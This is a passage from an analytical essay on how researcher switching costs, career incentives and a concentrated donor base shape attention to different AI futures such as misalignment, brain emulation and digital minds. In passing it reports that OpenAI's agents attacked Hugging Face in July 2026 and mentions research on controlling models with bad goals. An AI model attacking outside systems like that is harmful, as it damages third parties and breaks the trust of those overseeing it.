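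Warnings may be better at attracting shares than clicks. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds what its title states. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing. Clicking is private, but people share a story partly to show others what they care about. An editor who judges interest by shares could therefore overestimate how many readers want another article about extinction.

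## What moves researchers

Working on a danger can take a researcher years, far longer than reading about it. To take up a new subject, researchers need a post or grant that pays for the work, the prospect of publishable results, and the skill to get them. They also need colleagues who take the subject seriously. Some researchers pursue a question because they believe it deserves an answer, whatever that does for their career.

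Concern about a threat is separate from all these motives. A neuroscientist can be convinced that brain emulation matters without fearing anything, and an engineer can work on AI safety because a company pays well for it. Fear is easiest to detect when someone gives something up. A researcher who moves into AI safety may well be frightened, but the move doesn't prove it if it also brings a better salary and more citations.

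### The price of a new direction

The best estimate of what it costs to redirect scientists comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also issues calls for research on narrow subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much extra money scientists want before they will change direction.

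He first measured how close each scientist's earlier papers were to each call. The software compares topics and gives more weight to rare ones, so two documents that both discuss an obscure virus score higher than two that both discuss DNA. He then looked at who applied. His data contain about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the average chance that a scientist would answer a particular call was about 1 in 1,800. In simplified form, his model is

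Pr(apply) = *α* + *σS* + *φP* + *δn*,

where *S* is the similarity between the scientist's earlier work and the call, *P* is the money on offer, and *n* is the number of rivals the scientist expects. The last term matters because a large pot attracts competitors, and leaving them out would make scientists look less interested in money than they are. Comparing *σ* with *φ* gives the rate at which scientists trade money for familiarity.

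Researchers value familiarity highly. In one version of the model, a funding call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more funding raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that similarity matters mostly for the scientists whose work is closest to the call. Being in the closest 1% mattered roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

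Myers found that scientists would want about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a call can also become more attractive by being easier to win. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and one of average similarity would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would want about four times as much expected funding to choose the second project over the first.

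The abstract of an early version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of such a move at an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change in subject, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. The abstract of the published article gives no dollar figure, so the fourfold ratio is the safer number.

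Changing fields is hard partly because a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000 and some knowledge is useful only in one specialty. The researchers already in a field can also affect who enters it. Myers cites research by Azoulay and co-authors which found that scientists from neighbouring fields moved in after a scientist's early death or the retraction of a paper, perhaps because there was less competition or because a gatekeeper had gone. These newcomers presumably had the skills to do the work before, so something else had kept them out.

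The estimate may be too high for topics that scientists like. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls for subjects on which the NIH has no active grants. If scientists had avoided those subjects because they found them dull or unpromising, some of the extra money would compensate them for the topic rather than for the trouble of switching.

Myers has also given different answers about how long the effect lasts. In 2019 he wrote that winners' change of direction faded after four to five years, but in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, Myers (2023) answers "yes" to whether redirections persist. The difference matters to anyone trying to build a field, because it takes far more money to keep paying people to stay than to pay them once. But the published article suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for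 the extra cost.

### What researchers lose by moving

Grants can pay for a researcher's move to a new subject, but the resulting work may still get less notice. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) uses millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers move between subjects. It compares the journals a researcher cites in a new paper with those they cited in recent work. A score of zero means the mix of journals is the same, and one means there is no overlap.

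The further researchers moved into new areas, the less likely their new papers were to become highly cited. The penalty appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades. Papers that follow a large move are also less likely to get published. People whose work is going badly have more reason to try something else, which could explain part of this pattern. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied events that unexpectedly pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, and found a penalty there too.

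COVID-19 was the biggest of these events. Researchers who took it up often moved unusually far from their earlier work. Papers on the virus attracted many citations because so many people were writing about it, but those by researchers who had moved furthest tended to do worse than the others.

The pandemic shows that large numbers of researchers will accept such a penalty when a danger is real and near. It is weaker evidence for the threat hypothesis than it seems, because fear was not the only reason to switch topics. Governments released money quickly, journals wanted papers, and many laboratories had closed, so people could not carry on with their usual experiments. Citations are a poor measure of what the newcomers achieved, since a physicist's forecast of hospital admissions might have been very useful for a month and then never cited again.

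### How far away each future is

Myers's estimate comes only from medical research, and the pivot penalty describes research in general, so applying either to the futures compared here is an inference. It fits some of the differences between those futures well. A machine-learning researcher who starts attacking chatbots to find their faults can use the same code, chips and conferences as before. By Hill and colleagues' measure, this might hardly count as a move, because the researcher would still be citing work from familiar venues.

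Emulation is much further from almost all researchers' current work. It needs laboratories, microscopes and years of data from living animals, and few machine-learning researchers know how to prepare brain tissue. They could help with some parts, such as software that traces neurons through images, but someone else has to supply the images. Neuroscientists are closer to the subject, but a ten-year project to model an insect is risky for anyone on a three-year contract.

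A shortage of research jobs and doubts about the subject's respectability explain the small number of papers on digital minds better than the need for retraining does. Testing whether a language model can accurately report its own internal states takes much the same skills as other interpretability research, and philosophers of mind need hardly any retraining to write about machine experience. If retraining were the main obstacle, the subject should have grown almost as easily as red-teaming.

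Research on controlling models that have bad goals is a similar exception. It uses ordinary machine-learning skills, and people who fear superintelligence have an obvious reason to take it up, but it accounts for only nine papers in the classification of three conferences. The subject is new, so the number may rise. For now, being able to switch easily and having a reason to worry do not seem to be enough to draw many researchers to the subject, at least among those who publish at conferences.

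Timing is another obstacle to research on distant futures. In the same slides, Myers presents a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which a researcher divides effort between a subject that pays now and one that may pay later. Let *p* be the chance that demand moves to the second subject, and *v* the chance that somebody else overtakes the researcher's result before then. A success in the present subject pays immediately, and pays again later if demand stays put and nobody has overtaken it. Its relative value is

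1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *p*).

A success in the later subject has value only if demand moves and the result still leads the field, so its value is (1 − *v*)*p*. If *p* is one half and there are no rivals, the present subject is worth three times as much to the researcher (1.5 against 0.5). With an 80% chance of being overtaken, it is worth eleven times as much (1.1 against 0.1).

Society benefits no matter who makes the discovery, so in this model researchers put less effort into the subject with later rewards than would be best for society, and the gap grows with competition. Machine learning is extremely competitive, and the rewards from work on emulation and digital minds lie mainly in the future. The model therefore predicts neglect of both without any reference to fear. It also assumes that researchers can estimate these rewards, which is doubtful for a technology that may never work.

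Changing fields is hard, which gives some protection against this neglect. Myers points out that people who are stuck in a field are valuable if the field later turns out to matter. The same difficulty that keeps machine-learning researchers out of brain mapping also keeps brain mappers from leaving, even when AI companies offer higher salaries.

### Who writes the new safety papers

AI safety has grown fast enough that its newcomers' motives matter. In the classification of papers from three conferences, authors with no visible link to the established field accounted for about 85% of the growth in yearly safety papers between 2019 and 2026.

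The list of established organisations included Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which appear on 107, 74 and 51 of the safety papers from all years. So most of the newcomers did not work for the best-known AI companies either. MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, led only 48 papers, though that was more than any other organisation. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, about 5% of the total.

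These figures undercount the influence of safety organisations. A student may choose a subject after reading a paper from Anthropic, or use a test that a donor paid for, without mentioning either in the acknowledgements. People also leave training programmes and publish elsewhere. But the figures do show that safety donors don't directly pay for most of the papers.

Ease of publication probably explains many of the rest. Anyone can download an open model, find a new way to make it misbehave and write up the result within months. The older subject of adversarial robustness, which studies how small changes to an input can fool a model, was the largest part of safety research from 2020 to 2022, and researchers could apply similar methods to chatbots. Comparing acceptance rates would show whether safety papers are easier to publish, but the classification covers only accepted papers.

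Fashion is harder to separate from worry. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release and the public warnings about extinction. A researcher who started a project in 2023 could have been alarmed, curious about a new product, or following what others were working on. The subjects researchers chose give a hint about their motives. Interpretability overtook robustness in 2023 and stayed popular, but it appeals equally to people who want to detect hidden goals and people who like puzzles. Very few newcomers chose subjects that only make sense as protection against a hostile system.

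Company interest may have worked indirectly, through jobs and prestige. A doctoral student who hopes to join an AI company has good reason to study what its researchers study. The companies' papers are also more widely cited. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 78 citations per generative AI paper from five large companies, against 22 for papers from six leading American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities.

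### What companies study

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. They divided credit for papers from several institutions by the number of authors from each. On this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies were thus slightly more interested in safety than academics were, if safety includes ordinary reliability.

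Companies and universities study different risks. Companies increasingly focus their research on alignment and pre-release testing, while universities now do nearly all the work on ethics and bias. Both pay little attention to what happens once people use the products. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on eight such subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found that these papers made up 4% of company research papers and 6% of academic ones. They found 53 academic papers on misinformation and 8 from companies.

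They found only six company papers and sixteen academic ones on how AI systems affect people's behaviour, and none of these dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots. They searched titles and abstracts for a short list of words, so they would have missed a paper on "emotional dependence", for example. But the result agrees with Chalkidis and Søgaard's conference count, which used different terms and found almost nothing on addiction.

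Strauss and colleagues blame two causes for what AI companies choose to study and publish. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that their products do harm, especially when people are suing them over it. They also inherited an "x-risk" ideology, which holds that the danger comes from the model itself and what it might do on its own. On this account, fear of superintelligence influenced what companies study, because alignment and testing began among people worried about extinction.

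The second cause is an interpretation, because the study counted papers and did not survey anyone about motives. Alignment training also has an obvious commercial use, since a model that follows instructions is far easier to sell. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations. A company would publish much the same papers on alignment training whether it was motivated by fear or profit.

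Companies that feared their models and companies that cared only about profit would differ more on research with no commercial benefit, such as work on control and deception. The fearful companies would put a lot of effort into these subjects, and the others would ignore them. There are few conference papers on either subject from anyone, but this doesn't show which motive drives companies, because they may do such work and keep it private. Strauss and colleagues report that published research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

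Academics can't easily fill the gaps, because companies hold the records of how people use their systems. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier has no access to the conversations. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a lack of data limits the field more than a lack of interest. Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their records to outside researchers. This is unsurprising, since they work for a project devoted to AI disclosure, but opening the records would remove a real barrier.

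### What AI researchers want others to do

Most AI researchers think safety deserves more effort. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. About 70% of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority than it had, the news site DailyAI reported. The share who wanted "much more" priority had risen a lot since 2016.

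The newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024), sums up respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so opinion may have shifted again.

The respondents were AI researchers in general, so their answers are better evidence of concern than a survey of safety specialists would be. However, people with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. Respondents might also want a subject to get more priority for different reasons, such as fear of superintelligence, dislike of unreliable products, or hope of more funding for their own laboratory.

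In 2023, 70% of surveyed researchers wanted more safety research, but in 2026 only 8.3% of conference papers were about safety. Both figures can be right, since researchers can want more safety research without wanting it to dominate the field. But Myers's results suggest why this support leads to new research so slowly. A researcher can sincerely believe that more people should work on safety and still prefer their own next project to be like their last one. A survey could test the strength of that belief by asking how much pay, or how many citations, researchers would give up to work on safety themselves.

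## What moves funders

Researchers usually need funding to change direction, and in AI safety it often comes from a single foundation. Funders choose which subjects to advertise, whom to approach and what to refuse, so they can change how much of the attention a possible future gets without changing anyone's opinion of it.

### One large donor

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the $566 million that Manifund lists for 2025. A standard measure from economics converts such shares into an effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. If *s* is each funder's share of the total, the formula is

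effective number = 1 / Σ*s*².

The result is about 1.8 for the eight funders that gave money in 2025 and about 3.0 for the thirteen that expect to give in 2026. Although the number of funders rises by five, the money spreads out by the equivalent of little more than one additional funder.

The double counting in Manifund's list makes these figures uncertain. Removing the repeats would probably raise Coefficient's share, since they mostly inflate the totals of smaller funds. Leaving out Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund raises the share to 75%. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for its 2025 giving lowers it to 69%. On any of these figures, Coefficient gives more than twice as much as all the other funders combined.

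Acknowledgements in research papers show a similar pattern. Authors thanked Coefficient, under its old name, in 120 conference papers on safety. The Long-Term Future Fund came next with 10, followed by the Future of Life Institute with 8. But most safety papers include no thanks to any of the three, so Coefficient dominates AI safety philanthropy but not AI safety research as a whole.

Coefficient's influence is greatest over specialised organisations. A 2026 forum post on the shortage of grantmakers cites an estimate by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that many such organisations get about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient's grants. The post also estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators for technical safety, who handled more than $140 million that year,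 or roughly $47 million each.

### Calls, invitations and career grants

Only six of the thirteen funders on Manifund's list accept general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. The others mostly find projects through their own research or publish calls on subjects they have chosen. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. Coefficient is more open, with broad calls for training programmes and events, but it usually finds projects itself.

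A funder that looks for projects can back work that nobody has proposed yet, but it can miss whatever its staff have not thought of. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for open applications for this reason. The fund expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for, though it expects to give only about $4 million in 2026.

A call for proposals can define a research topic before any researcher has taken it up. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint call with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It explains why the subject matters, lists questions to study and supplies a reading list. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. If more papers on middle powers appear in 2027, much of the interest would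 have started with these two foundations rather than with researchers, and a count of papers wouldn't show that.

Funders can also influence a project after shortlisting it. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives shortlisted applicants four weeks to revise their proposals with a "research sponsor". This probably improves many proposals, but it also lets the sponsor steer a project towards the institute's interests without rejecting it.

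Career grants fund people rather than projects. BlueDot Impact pays people up to $200,000 to switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and by November 2026 it had made 95 such grants, averaging about $59,000. These grants help cover the cost of changing direction that Myers measured among medical researchers. A machine-learning engineer who already worries about AI may need only a year's income to make the switch, so the worry and the grant can both be necessary.

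### Catastrophe as a condition of support

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find founders for new AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* argues that, until recently, AI had no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators or finance's independent auditors. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation. The most promising organisations can get more than $200 million.

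Applicants can propose their own ideas, but Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI", as well as any that its systems judge an AI to have written, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its separate call on AI governance also excludes work that is unlikely to have major relevance to "global catastrophic risks from AI". Coefficient's *We want the world's top talent at the helm* says that it expects many of its best founders to come through talent scouts, events and people who collect a bounty for referring a successful founder, rather than through the open form.

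Both programmes therefore support only work connected to a threat. A proposal to protect digital minds from cruel owners would probably fail Tailwind's filter unless the applicant connected it to a catastrophe. A plan for brain emulation might pass if its author presented emulation as a safer route to advanced AI. These rules don't cover everything Coefficient funds, and Good Ventures has been open to work on digital minds since 2025. But a proposal for a new organisation is more likely to get funding if it addresses a danger.

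This also makes proposals poor evidence of what applicants feel. Someone who is just curious about how language models work has good reason to describe a project as protection against disaster. If that wording carried over into publications, readers would think researchers were more frightened than they are. This doesn't seem to happen very often, since Silva and Oduro found so few conference papers on catastrophic dangers, but reports and forum posts may be different.

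### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund delegates its choices to outside evaluators, or "recommenders", using the S-Process. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the version that Lightcone Commons now uses. Each participant draws a curve for every organisation that shows how much they value the next dollar it receives. The participants then take turns giving to whichever organisation they value most at that point. If someone values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points, the second at 4, and the first $100,000 for group B at 6, the money goes to A, then B, then A again, so a strong favourite gets funded early without taking everything.

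The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) divided its main 2026 round into three tracks. It expected the Main Track, with six recommenders, to distribute $10–20 million, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks, with three recommenders each, to distribute $2–4 million each. Manifund reports the recommenders' actual recommendations.

| Track | Expected ($m) | Recommended ($m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main | 10–20 | 13.49 |
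| Freedom | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | 10.40 |
| **Total** | **14–28** | **63.13** |

The last row in the table's body is apparently an average of the recommenders' valuations. The Freedom Track received almost half the money, nearly eight times the upper end of its estimate.

The track focuses on how to avoid "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies or elsewhere, and how to use AI to make people freer. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) lists more detailed aims, including protecting free speech, privacy and private property, and preserving the sovereignty of self-governing territories. Shapira was a recommender in the Main Track. The Fairness Track covers ways to give disempowered people more influence over AI and to resist monopolies.

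Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the fund created both tracks in 2024 because a group seeking consensus may neglect values that have become associated with the political left or right, even if everyone would benefit from them. The fund therefore gave each value its own evaluators. It says neither track exists to support a political side.

Some of the $31.22 million could go to groups that do not work on freedom. Recommenders in every track can evaluate every eligible application, so the Freedom Track's three recommenders could favour an ordinary technical laboratory if they thought its work would help. A track's total shows whose recommendations the money followed, but it also depends on the donors' preferences, since both donors and recommenders put numbers into the S-Process.

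The fund usually distributes more than it estimates. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* covers eleven earlier rounds, most of which exceeded their estimates and none of which fell short. In 2024, for example, the fund distributed $19.86 million after expecting $5–15 million. The 2026 application notice named only Tallinn as a donor, so Moskovitz's money explains much of the increase. But Tallinn's share alone exceeded the upper estimate for the whole round, and a second donor doesn't explain why the Freedom Track overtook the Main Track.

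The Freedom Track's success suggests that donors don't fear only rogue machines. The main danger it addresses is people using obedient AI to dominate others. That future has a hostile agent and may be near, so the round is compatible with the threat hypothesis. With only three evaluators, though, a different group might have produced a very different total.

Alarm also sometimes counted against applicants. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which carries out the grants, can refuse one if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. It declined some applications the recommenders wanted to fund, and says it won't support work likely to inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund also withdrew a recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF".

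The company asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that these organisations had no power to decide, although early messages to the recommenders had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. The company chose organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, so they know the field well, but some may also compete with the applicants for money or influence. Five remain anonymous, which makes it hard to check for such conflicts.

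The fund is also running smaller rounds of $2–4 million each on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It links the last two to AI, reasoning that how people treat animals now may influence how AI treats other minds later, and that more intelligent humans might keep pace with machines that could otherwise replace them. The climate and animal rounds also accept projects unrelated to AI.

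### Dependence on a few donors

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argued in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that money is only part of what sustains the field's ideas. They examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, people who share ideas from existential risk studies and effective altruism recruit newcomers, produce research, and then cite that research as a reason to recruit more. The analysis is qualitative, so it can't measure how many people would have done different work without these activities.

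Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and later transferred its own career-transition programme to BlueDot, with more funding. Someone can now take a BlueDot course, use one BlueDot grant to leave their job and another to start a project, and then get an introduction to Coefficient for the next stage. Each step helps people who want to work on AI safety. But a newcomer who has doubts about the field's main assumptions may only be able to discuss them with people funded by the same source.

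Funders also still use prizes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5–20 million to reward AI companies and others for starting independently supervised inspections between laboratories. The fund aims to create an activity that barely exists, much as a call for proposals can create a research topic.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk relied too much on one moral outlook, which values a very large and technologically advanced future. They wanted the field to become more diverse and its policy advice more democratic. In a forum post about the paper, Cremer also called for breaking up large funding bodies and making organisations less dependent on technology billionaires. Senior colleagues had warned Cremer and Kemp that they might lose future grants if they criticised leading figures. The two did not know whether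 the warnings were justified. Even if they were not, researchers might censor themselves, and a funder willing to pay for criticism might never see the proposal.

Large funders accept much of the complaint about concentrated funding. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient argues that new donors could support areas and organisations that Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund, and would make the coalition behind AI safety and security more effective. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next grant. If so, dependence on one donor does measurable harm, because good projects go unfunded for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, the law restricts Good Ventures' support for lobbying because it is a private foundation.

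Coefficient would also advise many of those new donors. It is recruiting people who give more than $250,000 a year and appointed a managing director for its advisory work in October 2026. If the donors follow its recommendations, more people will pay for AI safety while the same staff still choose the projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years and depend on a tiny number of advisers. Hiring more advisers would help donors spend the money, but it would add variety to the projects funded only if the advisers disagreed.

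Lightcone Commons tries to keep donors' decisions separate. Donors can choose whose evaluations to follow, bring their own evaluators, and see nearly everything before they commit any money. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their giving in that round. The split is meant to discourage donors from waiting for someone else to pay first so that they can spend their own money on something only they care about. Such waiting may help explain why one donor pays for so much.

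Yet many people evaluate grants for more than one fund. Zvi Mowshowitz has taken part in four rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares, another Lightcone Commons evaluator, as a recommender. Lowe Lundin evaluates for Lightcone Commons and heads the Transformative AI Fund, and JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences. The number of independent opinions has therefore probably grown less than the effective number of funders.

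Pooling money does not necessarily make donors more willing to take risks. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closing, looked for projects that would make sense to a wide range of donors. This criterion tends to exclude politically sensitive work, which a single wealthy person could pay for without having to explain the choice to anyone.

### Money from AI companies

Some donors would lose money if their grantees succeeded in slowing AI down. The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious interest, since it owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded the company, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience. If the foundation funded research that led to strict limits on new models, its stake could lose value. Until it publishes a list of its AI resilience grants, outsiders can't tell whether its financial interest has affected its choices.

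The foundation has been more open about its community grants. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 non-profits that will share $50 million to explore uses of AI. The non-profits can choose any company's tools or none. This removes the simplest way for the grants to serve OpenAI, although wider use of AI could still benefit the company.

Anthropic may become an even larger source of donations. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which the forum post on grantmakers valued at $37.8 billion in total when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. The promises are not legally binding. One commenter feared that the money would go to technical research that suits AI companies rather than to campaigns to stop superintelligence. That's a reasonable concern about donors whose wealth comes from building AI, but most of the money has not arrived, so there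 are few grants to test it against.

A donor's financial interest isn't enough to predict what they will fund, as Tallinn shows. He led an early investment round in Anthropic and, according to Shapira, is one of its largest shareholders. Yet he says he wants to fund speed limits on training, liability laws, committees that could veto large-scale deployments, and global off-switches, any of which could cost Anthropic money. A full comparison of his priorities with his financial interest would have to include the proposals he turned down.

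On 22 October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits if their policy grants help those companies. The charity says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The arrangement removes a financial motive, but Coefficient may still want the companies it chose to do well. It also doesn't by itself address shares that individual donors own.

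Astralis avoids the problem earlier, by taking no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its budget. It therefore can't use the largest expected source of new money. The rule doesn't cover partners such as Macroscopic, which joined Astralis's call on middle powers and invests for profit in its own areas of interest.

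The AI companies' joint fund has the least separation from the companies that finance it. The Frontier Model Forum lists Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations alongside its founding companies as supporters of its AI Safety Fund. The independent Meridian Institute first managed the fund, but the Forum took over when Meridian announced its closure in 2025, so the companies' own association then decided which outside researchers to support. This created a stronger conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that any particular grant changed.

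Evidence that donors' business interests influence funding would have to include funding decisions. Reviewers could rate proposals without knowing who had applied, and one could then check whether a fund rejected projects that threatened the donor's business more often than others of similar quality. The known interventions have other explanations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew Wentworth's recommendation over his statements, and Moskovitz attributed Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 to limited attention and conviction. Donors' personal judgements clearly change what gets funded, but there is much less evidence that their shareholdings do.

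### The turn to security in public bodies

Governments could offer researchers some independence from private donors, but in 2025 Britain and the United States changed how they described the subject. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

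Research on misalignment continued after the change. In *How to apply* (2025), AISI opened the Alignment Project less than six months after the British renaming and asked for ways to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". In the United States, CAISI is helping with AI Forge, whose university grants cover interpretability and control, which safety researchers had already studied for years. The funders could have described both programmes in much the same way before 2025.

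Work on bias was the clearest loser, at least in Britain, where ministers removed it from the institute's remit. This partly fits the threat hypothesis, because security usually involves an adversary, and a misaligned system is easier to see as one than a hiring program that treats some applicants unfairly. But bias and online speech had also become partisan issues, especially in the United States, and officials may have avoided them for that reason. Comparing the institutes' spending by subject before and after the changes would show whether the new remit moved much money or mostly renamed existing work.

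Public funders choose projects more slowly than private donors. The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and planned to make its first decisions between 5 and 19 November, then pay researchers monthly in arrears as they met their milestones. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Slower procedures give officials time to consult other experts but make it hard to respond to a sudden danger.

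Digital minds have no obvious place in either the old description or the new one. A government can fund work on misaligned AI to protect its citizens, but research on digital minds can't be justified by national security if the possible victim is the machine. Its supporters will probably have to rely on private donors for longer, even if public money for AI safety keeps growing.

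## How attention should be divided among possible futures

A foundation that supplies most of a field's money also decides, even if unintentionally, how much attention each future gets. In a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson said that effort should be roughly proportional to how likely each scenario is, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". This extra weight could not be large at first, because people can't tell how extreme a scenario is, or how much they could change it, until they have explored it.

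### Hanson's rule and his numbers

Hanson thought 100 people would probably be enough for abstract work on what might go wrong with AI, and even 10 might be. He was more bothered by what other people interested in the future were thinking about. He believed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people think about the future on the side, and that far too many of them had settled on AI risk, where they could do little. He wanted someone to write a book about 20 future scenarios with only one chapter on AI risk.

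Hanson gave his clearest numbers in *Idea Talkers Clump*, a blog post defending his book on brain emulation. He estimated that human-level AI written as ordinary software gets at least 100 times as much attention as emulation, but he did not believe it was 100 times as likely to come first. He offered to pay $100 if ordinary AI came first in return for $1,000 if emulation did, a bet on which he would break even if emulation had a one-in-eleven chance. If attention were proportional to likelihood, that chance would give emulation a tenth as much attention as ordinary AI, at least ten times what he thought it was getting. Emulation now receives about a hundredth as much funding as AI safety, though Hanson was comparing amounts of discussion.

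He attributes the imbalance to how intellectuals choose topics, not to fear. He thinks intellectuals like to join a crowd because other people's interest confirms their own judgement, and that academics pick topics on which they can look impressive. In the interview, he added that people who worry about AI shame others into calling it the priority.

Hanson also thought that most of the work should wait. He argued that asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war would have been useless, and that engineers need a design for a nuclear plant before they can look for ways it could fail. Later generations will also know more and have more resources. He made an exception for the possibility that human-level AI could arrive in a single leap in any year. If it is 200 years away on average, that would mean a 0.5% chance of it arriving next year, which would justify preparing now. People will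 have plenty of warning if it instead needs a great many small advances, as Hanson expected, partly because the most cited papers in every academic field collect only a fairly small share of all citations.

Early alarm could also do harm. Enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, and the public has learned to ignore them. Hanson thought 100 cautious experts on AI risk could keep the public's trust, but not if 100,000 fans were shouting alongside them.

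The main published reply, *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, asks what the other 19 chapters would be about. It describes two broad possibilities: either technological development stops for good, or general AI becomes central to everything that follows, since even emulated people would go on to invent it. Part of this disagreement is about how to count scenarios. One chapter in 20 is proportional only if AI risk has about 5% of the total probability. Splitting the subject into takeovers, coups and mistreated digital minds turns one chapter into three without changing the total probability, whereas shares based on probability don't depend on how the list is divided.

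The reply is more convincing on timing. Today's research helps determine what kind of AI companies end up building, and a dangerous line of research is much easier to abandon while it is decades from working than after someone has published the code. Visible accidents may not be enough warning. If building general AI takes *N* years and making it safe takes *N* + 5, people could watch the accidents get worse every year without knowing how to stop them. Citations follow the same pattern in mathematics, yet nobody knew how close anyone was to proving the Poincaré conjecture until Perelman announced a proof in 2002, after a century of failed attempts.

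*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version of Hanson's argument, in which he again advises people to save most resources for future efforts. That advice is weaker now because Hanson wanted people to wait for concrete systems that go wrong, and OpenAI's agents went badly wrong when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. His complaint about the lack of variety remains more convincing because it depends less on timing.

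### Where the next dollar should go

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible should put the next dollar wherever it does the most good, rather than treat any particular split among futures as a goal in itself. How much good a dollar does in an area depends partly on how much others have already spent there. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* applies this test to a $100 million project.

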